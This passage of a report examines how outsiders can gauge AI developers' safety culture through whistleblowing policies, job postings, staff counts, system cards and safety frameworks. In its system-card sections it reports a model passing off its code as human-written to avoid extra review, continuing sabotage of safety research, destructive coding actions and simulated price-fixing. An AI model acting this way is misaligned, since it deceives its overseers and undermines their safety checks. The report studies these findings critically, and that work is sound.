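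The anonymous cases are no better for ranking companies. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 and xAI for five, but a company with more staff, more press attention or braver employees would produce more leaks even if its safety culture were no worse.

### Have companies published their whistleblowing policies?

Staff should be able to learn from a company's whistleblowing policy who receives a report, how it is investigated and what protection they have. When AIWI began a campaign for publication in July 2025, it found that five of six developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) had not published their policies. OpenAI had, but only after the dispute about its exit contracts. Some companies did not welcome the campaign, and The Information reports that one, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

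Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, which left four of the six policies unpublished. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework and leaves other misconduct to policies that were still private. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive.

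In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version makes AI safety a separate category of concern, and OpenAI promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30. AIWI judged that the policy fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but found no way for whistleblowers to appeal the outcome and no commitment to report on how well the system works. At that point Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. As of early December 2026, AIWI does not appear to have made a newer count.

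A policy is an artefact, so publishing it is weak evidence that staff trust it. AIWI's main campaign page, *AI Companies*, also asks companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive and how many whistleblowers later leave. None of the six companies did so in the 2025 count. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

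### Why silence is weak evidence

The absence of public complaints from a company's staff can be weak evidence that it is handling risk well. Suppose that *n* people know about a serious problem, and each independently has a probability *p* of disclosing it this year. The probability that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 90% for ten people with a 1% chance each. After a year without disclosures, a researcher who initially put the probability that there was no hidden problem at 50% should raise it to only about 53%.

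If 100 people know, the same calculation raises the chance to about 73%. That would be more reassuring if colleagues decided independently, but the same contracts and fears affect all of them. OpenAI's exit provision dated from 2019 and became public in 2024. Many people signed the agreements between those years, and almost none of them said so. An outsider who noticed in 2023 that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI might have thought they were content, when the contract forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the contract existed.

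Other pressures still discourage staff from speaking out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) repeats a British politician's statement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote the memoir about Facebook, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order against disparaging Meta. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. AIWI describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to search staff messages and work out who had seen leaked information. Colleagues of the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 may now be even warier of speaking out.

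A lack of internal reports isn't reassuring either. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Staff may report more when they expect managers to listen. A developer that received 40 internal safety reports in a year could therefore have a healthier culture than one that received none, but an outsider can't tell them apart if there are no public complaints about either.

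## What do job postings and staff counts reveal?

Job postings and staff counts based on job titles are unobtrusive indicators that researchers can use even when employees won't talk to them, so nobody has to risk a career to supply them. They show fairly well what kinds of people a company wants to hire, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles risk. Even counts of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200.

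### How to count postings

AI developers' careers pages are public, and a researcher can copy every open posting in an afternoon. Because companies take postings down, it is best to save the full text on dates fixed in advance. In 2026 Marketing Brew described an OpenAI posting for someone to lead the "strategic narrative" about its safety work, and the posting was already gone from the company's site.

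A single snapshot of job postings over-represents jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose a company advertises 5 safety jobs a month, which take four months each to fill, and 20 sales jobs a month, which take one month each. On any given day it has about 20 of each open, although it is hiring four times as many salespeople. A researcher can correct for this by collecting postings frequently and recording when each one appears and disappears.

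The next step is to remove irrelevant postings and duplicates, such as one job listed under three cities. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 American postings for privacy jobs and kept 1,143. They required a privacy term in the title and privacy duties in the description, because many employers mention privacy only in standard legal text. A study of AI developers would need a similar filter, since a company that describes its mission as safe AI may do so in every posting, including those for accountants.

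Researchers also need a written definition of a safety job before they start sorting. The OpenAI posting that Marketing Brew found is hard to classify. A search for "safety" would include it, but the person hired would explain the company's safety work to the public and to senior leaders, and might never test a model. Researchers could count a job only if its holder tests, restricts or monitors models, or helps decide whether to release them.

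Two people should then apply the definition separately and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when safety jobs are rare. Suppose two coders read 100 postings and each labels 10 as safety jobs, but only 5 postings get that label from both. They agree on 90 postings, but 85 of those are postings that neither coder labeled as safety jobs. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance agreement. It equals (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Here *a* is 0.90 and *e* is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

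### Coding by hand and by machine

In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) coded job postings by hand. They searched three job websites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, and added postings from mailing lists because the searches found few relevant ones. They collected 94 postings, of which 79 met their criteria. The lead researcher read them all and drew up codes for the company environment, occupation, qualifications and skills. A student then coded 10% of the postings, and the results were consistent with the lead researcher's.

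Rismani and Moon report no agreement statistic, and the 10% of postings that both coders coded comes to about eight of the 79. Even if the coders had agreed on all eight, they could plausibly have disagreed on as many as 31% of the rest. This uncertainty matters less in a study meant to describe a new profession than it would in one comparing companies, where a few disputed postings could change how the companies rank.

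Hand coding is impractical for millions of postings. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, to find jobs that involve building AI systems rather than using them. Experts first labelled 1,023 postings, counting a job if it clearly contributed to building AI systems, or if it might contribute and clearly required technical AI skills. The team then wrote more than 60 rules, using keywords or language model prompts, to roughly label another set of 50,000 postings. They trained the final classifier on this set and ran it on 484.6 million American postings dating back to 2010.

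The classifier identified 1.6 million AI development jobs. The same postings contained 80 million under CSET's older definition, which relied on occupation alone. This fifty-fold difference comes from the definition and the method.

CSET's classifier scored 91.7% on 108 hand-labelled postings using F1, a measure that combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. It caught about 96% of the AI development jobs and wrongly accepted about 11% of the others. Suppose a classifier for safety jobs had the same error rates and was used on a company's 1,000 openings, 50 of which were safety jobs. It would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 106 other postings, so fewer than a third of the jobs it flagged would be safety jobs. CSET's classifier must wrongly accept a much smaller share of ordinary postings, because it flagged only 0.3% of them,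 and many, such as nursing jobs, are easy to rule out. But many postings at an AI developer are close to the boundary, so a researcher studying one should check every flagged posting by hand.

### What AI developers are advertising for

The most careful public study of AI developers' vacancies, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). Within a year, the share of openings in sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI. Research roles made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

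Denain and Hutcheson did not measure safety hiring, so their findings do not show that both companies were losing interest in safety. Some safety jobs were presumably in the research category and others in engineering or policy. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a posting shows a role the company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and one posting could lead to one hire, ten or none.

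Counts from different dates can differ just because their authors defined the categories differently. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article whose author sorted the postings with an AI tool, put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Combining these figures with Epoch AI's into a single series would show a large change in hiring that may never have happened. The article also counts alignment researchers under research and security engineers under safety, so its safety category includes people who protect the company's network but leaves out those who study whether a model deceives its users.

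One author found no public openings on OpenAI's alignment team and took this as further evidence that the company had cut back on safety. That may be right, but a team might also have no public openings because it is fully staffed or recruits through personal contacts.

The share of a company's job openings that count as safety work can vary several-fold depending on the definition. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website that collected postings in May, lists 18 openings at Anthropic under safety and alignment, 48 under trust and safety (which usually means preventing misuse) and 25 under legal and compliance. Together these were 21% of Anthropic's openings, which implies a total of about 430. Safety and alignment alone would be about 4%, or 15% with trust and safety included. The website attributes the 21% to the demands of big corporate customers and says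 it "isn't idealism", but a count of openings can't show why a company created them.

Counts from curated job boards also depend on which jobs the staff find and choose to list. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, a 2025 article from a careers charity, reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but the charity acknowledges that its staff have become better at finding jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) avoids this problem by taking postings directly from employers' hiring systems. It still misses jobs that employers never advertise, which it says include many senior ones, so a company could hire a new head of safety without the job appearing in the data.

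The text of one posting can be more informative than the number of postings. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The posting shows which danger the company was willing to spend money on, and a researcher could compare the salary with what OpenAI offers people who make its models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson found that postings are most useful when they reveal something new, such as a hardware product. The same probably applies to safety, so a company's first posting for someone to investigate whether its models sabotage tests would tell researchers more than its fifth for a content moderator.

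### A falling share and a rising number

Suppose a company has 200 job openings one year, 20 of them in safety, and 600 the next year, 30 of them in safety. The number of safety openings has risen by half, but their share of all openings has fallen from 10% to 5%. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could report the falling share while the company's press office reports the rising number.

The number of safety staff is more useful for judging whether the company can do more safety work than before, and their share of all staff is more useful for judging its priorities as it grows. Neither shows whether safety work is keeping up with the risk. Thirty people might be plenty if the company releases the same models to more customers, but too few if it releases three times as many models.

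Safety's share of openings can also fall while its share of staff barely changes. Suppose the company started with 1,000 staff, of whom 50 worked on safety, and that it fills every opening and nobody leaves. Safety staff would make up 5.8% of the total after the first year (70 of 1,200) and 5.6% after the second (100 of 1,800).

The same arithmetic applies to Epoch AI's figures, which show jobs outside sales falling from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings. If total openings doubled over that year, the number of jobs outside sales would still have risen by about two-thirds. Researchers should therefore publish the number of safety openings and the total number of openings as well as the percentage.

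### Counting the people already there

Researchers usually count current staff by searching LinkedIn and similar sites for a company's employees, then reading their job titles and descriptions. These counts can be inaccurate because some people have no profile and others forget to update theirs after they leave. Titles often don't show what someone works on, because many engineers and researchers at AI developers have the title "member of technical staff".

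*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post, estimated that 15 people worked full-time on technical safety research at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made an "intuitive guess". One reader pointed out that an organisation appeared twice, and another thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. A third noticed that the author kept revising estimates for past years upwards and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The author thought it plausible that the post underestimated staff numbers at the large companies, and added that it missed people who work on safety only part of the time.

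Researchers could estimate the size of a safety team by comparing two lists. If they find 60 safety staff through LinkedIn and 50 through the author lists of safety papers, and 30 people are on both, then LinkedIn lists 30 of the 50 authors, or 60%. If it lists the same share of the whole team, the team has about 100 people. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who publish are probably more likely to have a LinkedIn profile, so the true number would tend to be higher than 100.

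The best-known count comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. She called this a rough estimate. The column also called the money spent on safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on making models more powerful.

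Mentat reports that Olson's column does not define "safety" or explain how she counted. The column gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. The OpenAI figure suggests a broad definition, well beyond alignment research, but that is too little information for anyone to repeat the count. It is still fairly safe to conclude that safety staff are a small minority, because their share would be under 7% even if Olson had missed half of them. Her figures are much less suitable for ranking the companies.

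The figure of about 200 for OpenAI also has an on-the-record source. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, the court heard from Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety panel. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that he put the number of people working on safety at about 200 and named their teams. The table lists this count with three others, including one from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and spoke to Fortune (2024), and one from an older post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*.

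| Source | Who counts as safety staff at OpenAI | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* | Alignment researchers | About 30 |
| Kokotajlo in Fortune, August 2024 | Staff working on the safety of AGI | About 16, down from about 30 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 |
| Kolter's testimony, spring 2026 | Teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | About 200 |

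Kolter probably counted many kinds of work that the others left out, since otherwise these numbers would mean that OpenAI's safety staff halved and then grew thirteen-fold. As head of the safety panel, he had some reason to count generously, but he named the teams, so others can dispute which ones should count.

The share of staff working on safety also depends on which total is used. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* estimated that 30 people worked on alignment research, 100 on capabilities research and 15 on policy research, so alignment made up about 21% of research staff. Evans (2026) cites a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Kolter's figure of 200 would be about 4% of the 4,500, but that total includes salespeople and recruiters, so the 4% and 21% are not comparable. OpenAI would need about 356 safety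 staff to keep the same share of 8,000. Securities filings may eventually provide firmer totals.

### When are departures unusual?

Kokotajlo's count implies that about 14 of 30 people had left. He told Fortune that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products. To judge whether 14 is a lot, we need to know how many would have left anyway.

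Suppose normal turnover is 15% a year. Four or five of the 30 would then leave in one year, and about eight in two years. If people decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more would be less than one in 10,000 over one year, but about 2% over two. But people don't decide independently. A respected manager's resignation can prompt several others, so 14 departures may have only two or three separate causes.

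The departure rate among safety researchers is best compared with the rate among other researchers at the same company over the same months, since rivals may be trying to hire both groups. If 45% of OpenAI's other researchers had also left, the rate among its safety researchers would not be unusual. Newspapers can't supply this comparison because they report safety researchers' resignations but not database engineers'.

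Departures also don't show how much work has stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of OpenAI's dissolved superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Both accounts could be right if the other teams took over part of the work with fewer or less experienced people. A researcher could check whether the company still publishes on the same problems and who writes the papers.

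Where departing staff go is also informative. In July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a senior safety and policy executive was leaving OpenAI and that several former staff had already joined Anthropic. A safety researcher who moves from one developer to another changes both companies' counts but not the industry's. If many more safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, that would be some evidence that they prefer Anthropic, though they might also be following friends or a higher salary. Dismissals, such as those of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026, need a separate column because the company made the decision.

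Low turnover wouldn't be reassuring by itself, because unhappy employees may stay until they can sell their equity. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Chang wrote.

### Authority, competence and other titles

A safety team's size doesn't show whether it can stop a launch. Five people who can delay a release may have more influence than 200 who write reports managers can ignore. Mira Murati said she had to step in to make sure OpenAI's safety board reviewed a model, which a headcount would not have shown. A team with formal authority still needs staff to use it. A sharp critic of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that they were "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's safety panel, particularly if it could hire people.

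Staff counts also don't measure ability. If a company loses ten safety researchers who have tested every model since its first and hires twelve new graduates, its safety headcount rises even though the team has less experience. Postings can list the qualifications a company wants, but not those of the person it hires or what that person ends up doing. Rismani and Moon interviewed 14 people in responsible AI jobs because they recognised that postings "may not represent the reality of these roles".

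People whose job titles don't mention safety do a lot of safety work. Yener and colleagues found that more than half of the privacy job postings they studied mentioned AI, and that employers often add AI oversight to an existing privacy job. At an AI developer, the engineer who builds the software for running tests may matter as much to safety as the researcher who designs them. Counting a company's publications can catch some of this work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort companies' research by title into safety, capabilities and other topics, which picks up safety research by people with any job title. This method misses whatever a company keeps private, and the paper's author warns against comparing Google DeepMind, which has an index of papers, with companies that publish research mainly as blog posts.

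Companies with stronger safety cultures may not have more staff with safety titles. A company might need few specialists because every engineer checks for dangerous behaviour, or many because nobody else does. Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of effort as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their computing power. A team of ten with thousands of chips and many AI agents could run more safety tests than a team of fifty without them, but an outsider who counted job titles would conclude that the larger team did more.

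## What do system cards and safety frameworks reveal about internal practice?

A company's system cards describe the tests it ran on its models, and its safety framework sets out what it has promised to do about the results. Both are artefacts in Schein's sense, meaning visible products of a culture. The company writes them with regulators, customers and journalists in mind, so a flattering card is weak evidence of a healthy culture. Unflattering details, omissions and changes between versions are often more informative.

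### What a system card contains and who writes it

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model. The cards have since grown, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. The two are versions of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and went only to vetted partners. The card covers whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or hack into computers, how it responds to harmful requests, whether it deceives its users, and how well it does ordinary work.

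The company's staff write the card, mostly from tests they designed and ran. Outside testers also contribute, and for the June 2026 card they included METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The company still decides where their findings go. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies it assessed a score of 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

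Anthropic also asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, whether a near-final draft of the card's section on the new model's behaviour misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. It gave Mythos Preview access to many internal Slack channels for the review. Mythos Preview judged the draft fair, but added that staff had expected some of the ways the new model was worse, because they resulted from decisions to improve it elsewhere, and that the draft did not explain those decisions. This is valuable evidence about culture because it suggests that people at Anthropic knowingly accepted a trade-off, but it doesn't show who agreed or whether anyone objected. Anthropic thought the review was slightly more positive than the list of concerns that came with it, and published the review without the list. A human auditor with the same Slack access would be a much better source of evidence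 than the company's own model.

Some of the most believable evidence in a system card is incidental. In a list of a model's shortcomings as a researcher, Anthropic describes the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic included the example to show that the model could not replace its staff, but the example also suggests that AI-written code gets an extra review at the company. An interviewer could ask a former employee whether that is true and how often people skip the extra review.

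### Completeness against a checklist

Researchers can assess a system card by comparing it with a list of what it should contain. One such list, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. They had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about how important the criteria were.

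At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least partly, and 8 of them fully. The best-reported individual test in the Claude 4 card, however, met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met only 5 of 19.

Some of the missing details would change a reader's view of the model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported results from an easier version of a test of solving problems in virology experiments, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests no progress. On the version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The designers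 published that recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI may not have been hiding anything.

None of the three cards stated clearly which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. This is the most serious gap for research on safety culture. Because NASA's original standard of no O-ring erosion was on record, Vaughan could trace how the agency's standards slipped. If a company does not publish in advance what result would stop a release, it can accept slightly worse results each time without outsiders noticing. The companies may be stricter internally than their cards suggest. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its tests, and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests but not how they combine.

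A checklist measures only what companies report, so it can't show whether an unreported step was skipped or taken. Developers have some good reasons not to report a step, since details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues also chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time, and thought that reporting was improving, so their figures are weak evidence about the cards of late 2026.

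### Letting language models do the scoring

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the public documents of 50 AI models. Software searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The scoring cost less than $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most companies scored below 60%. Documents were weakest on deception by the model, where they lost 148 of the 200 available points (four per model).

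The low price is attractive for anyone who wants to track many companies, but Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human coders. Three language models can easily miss the same things, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people who read the documents separately. It is also unclear what the software scored, because the text describes 23 topics and the table of weights lists 36.

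The weights cause a bigger problem. The sections on critical risks and safety tests together make up 45% of the score, so a company could reach 55% without disclosing anything about either. The critical risks section, worth 20%, covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, child safety and privacy, so a company could omit all five topics and still reach 80%. Reporting the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, earns one point, the same as naming the organisation that built the model.

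The *Atlas* scored xAI near 80% in December 2025, the same month the AI Safety Index's expert panel gave the company a D for safety overall. The two results are compatible, because a company can write in detail about a model it should not have released. But a researcher who used the *Atlas* score to measure safety culture would have ranked xAI among the best in the industry.

### From the headline to the evidence

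Comparing a system card with earlier ones can reveal changes that a single card would not. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found, for example, that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data, though it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google.

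Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that only chosen partners could test Mythos 5, and that Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its main index on Fable 5, Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks, so the score partly measured Opus. Simula found similar obstacles in the cards from OpenAI and Google.

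Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". A reader can check this by comparing the headline with the tests behind it.

Anthropic's launch announcement described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". It cites one section of the system card, which reports an automated audit. In about 2,900 simulated investigations, one AI tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the result. The announcement's claim fairly describes the average score. The table lists the claim alongside other results from the card.

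| Test | Mythos 5 or Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Automated audit, overall misaligned behaviour | Similar |
| AISI: partly refuses to help with safety research | Less often (7.2% against 15.5%) |
| AISI: continues sabotage of safety research that is already under way | More often (14% against 1%) |
| Anthropic: destructive actions while coding | More often, though rare for both |
| Andon Labs: running a simulated vending machine business | Started price-fixing, which Opus 4.8 did not |

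The 14% figure is probably the most worrying, but it appears on page 130 and Anthropic left it out of the executive summary. This supports Simula's criticism, because someone who read only the announcement or the summary would be too reassured.

But Simula's own summary also leaves out context when it states that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions. The figure compares the rates AISI found for Mythos 5 (14%) and Mythos Preview (2%). AISI started each model partway through a task in which the earlier steps, written in advance, already sabotaged the research, and then recorded whether the model continued the sabotage. When Mythos 5 began a task from scratch, it never sabotaged the research. AISI thought the increase was noteworthy but warned that a model may never be placed partway through such sabotage in real use. Without this context,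 a reader might think that Mythos 5 regularly sets out to sabotage safety research.

The evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide bad results is fairly weak. Anthropic printed AISI's conclusions at length, including the most critical ones, and the card's executive summary mentions reckless actions and worse responses to users who talk about suicide. In the card for the next release, Anthropic states near the front that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". More plausibly, the people who write the card and the people who write the announcement have different ideas of what readers need to know, which would fit Schein's view that one company contains several cultures.

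Researchers should also avoid simply counting the bad results. A careless company may find fewer faults because it runs fewer tests.

Cards can also change after publication. Simula criticised a safeguard that made the model worse at certain advanced tasks without telling the user. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced it with one that hands such requests to an Opus model, and rewrote the description in the card. A list of changes at the front records this, but readers who skip it could easily miss that the earlier safeguard was of a different kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar list, which shows that the company removed a misattributed quotation the day after publication. Not every company keeps such lists, so researchers should save each version on the day it appears.

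### When the card comes out

OpenAI and Anthropic published the cards for o3 and Claude 4 on the day each model launched. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a first, brief card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying the March release was experimental. The version Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June.

The late card shows that Google's managers did not treat a published card as a condition for letting the public use the model. It does not show that the tests were late, because Google could have finished them before March and taken longer to write them up. The explanation for the delay also suggests that a label could postpone a safety report even though the public was already using the model. The dispute about OpenAI's safety board raised a similar problem, since it was partly about whether a new version of a model needed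 a fresh review.

A researcher would want to know four dates for each release: when the tests ended, when managers decided to launch, when the public got access and when the card appeared. Outsiders usually know only the last two. Under STREAM, developers would state how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, which would help outsiders check reports such as the one that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. A single late card could have an innocent cause, but that explanation would be less plausible if a company's cards were late for every major launch and on time for every minor one.

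### What does NVIDIA's 75% measure?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes an item called "strong risk culture", so it is a useful test of whether anyone can measure culture from a policy document. The chipmaker NVIDIA received the highest score on this item, 75%.

The score is based on a few sentences in NVIDIA's framework. The company describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers, and product managers", with training and open discussion of ethics. It also describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams that reveal early warning signs. These would be excellent habits, but the scorers had no evidence of how many engineers had taken part in a drill, or of what managers did after an interview revealed a warning sign.

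NVIDIA's 75% on this item is very weak evidence that its culture is good, though this doesn't mean the culture is bad. If the item had good construct validity, NVIDIA should also do reasonably well on closely related items, since engineers are unlikely to volunteer warnings unless they feel safe doing so. But it scored 10% for a culture of speaking up, 0% for audit, 0% for board oversight, and 16% overall. The simplest explanation is that the item measures whether somebody wrote a good paragraph about daily work.

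The item on speaking up has a similar weakness. xAI scored 75% because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI, whose framework did not promise to protect staff from retaliation, scored 25%. But the study scored only the frameworks. When AIWI checked in July 2025, OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, where employees could read exactly how to report a concern, and xAI had not.

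The overall scores are even less suitable as a measure of culture. The study's three items on culture carry 2.5% of the total weight, and NVIDIA's 75% added only about 0.6 percentage points to its overall 16%. The scores also depend on expert judgement at every step. According to the study's disclosure, SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

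The study does not present its scores as measures of practice. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of 65 criteria. The study suggests that some of them may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. NVIDIA could be an example.

### Promises that change

Changes to a framework are better evidence of internal practice than the score of any one version. In version 2 of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to updating its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, through further tests and revised threat models. In version 3 it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also began letting managers who decide whether to release a model consider how much risk it would add to that from competitors' models. xAI similarly replaced "would" with "may" in several places between its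 February 2025 draft and its final version that August, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Neither company gave a clear reason, so an outsider can't tell whether it had learned that the old promise was unworkable or had found it inconvenient. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Because it explained its reasoning at length, readers can dispute the reasons and test them against what the company does next, which they can't do with an unexplained "may".

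Researchers can also use a company's promises to decide what to ask about. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. But the framework also lets those leaders make decisions without the group. An interviewer could ask how often that has happened and who decided the group wasn't needed.

### Company language and published research

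*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines the vocabulary of 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 OpenAI used such words 7 times, compared with 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". The article with the most ethics-related words announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics".

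Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant "ethics washing", which usually means talking about ethics to look good without changing anything. The counts don't support this well, because OpenAI hardly mentions ethics. They are better evidence that the company prefers to describe its problems as technical risks. That preference could affect whom it hires and whose objections it takes seriously, but word counts can't show that it does. The figures are also totals, so they rise when the company publishes more. The labels on old articles are unreliable evidence too, because OpenAI has changed some of them. For example, a 2023 article first published under "Safety & Alignment" is now under "Safety".

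Research papers take more effort than web articles, so they may be a better sign of a company's priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues picked out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 on generative AI, and compared companies' output with universities'. They found that companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear afterwards, such as bias. This finding fits OpenAI's vocabulary. But companies can withhold papers, and publishing a testing method doesn't show that anyone used it before the last launch.

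### Why these documents are worth keeping

System cards and safety frameworks have three advantages over most other evidence about AI developers. They have dates, several companies publish them in roughly similar form, and a company can't easily disown them. A saved copy of a framework is harder to dispute than a former employee's memory of what managers promised in 2025. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation.

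xAI's record in 2025 shows how useful the dates can be. In February it published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised to share test results. The model's scores on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August xAI published the final framework, and the thresholds were gone.

The documents do not show why xAI removed them. Staff may have concluded that the tests were poor measures of danger, or managers may not have wanted a published limit that their newest model had already exceeded. Outsiders could discover this sequence without a leak, and a researcher who interviews someone from xAI can now ask who proposed the change and whether Grok 4's results came up.

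## What is learned when the company grants access or the law compels disclosure?

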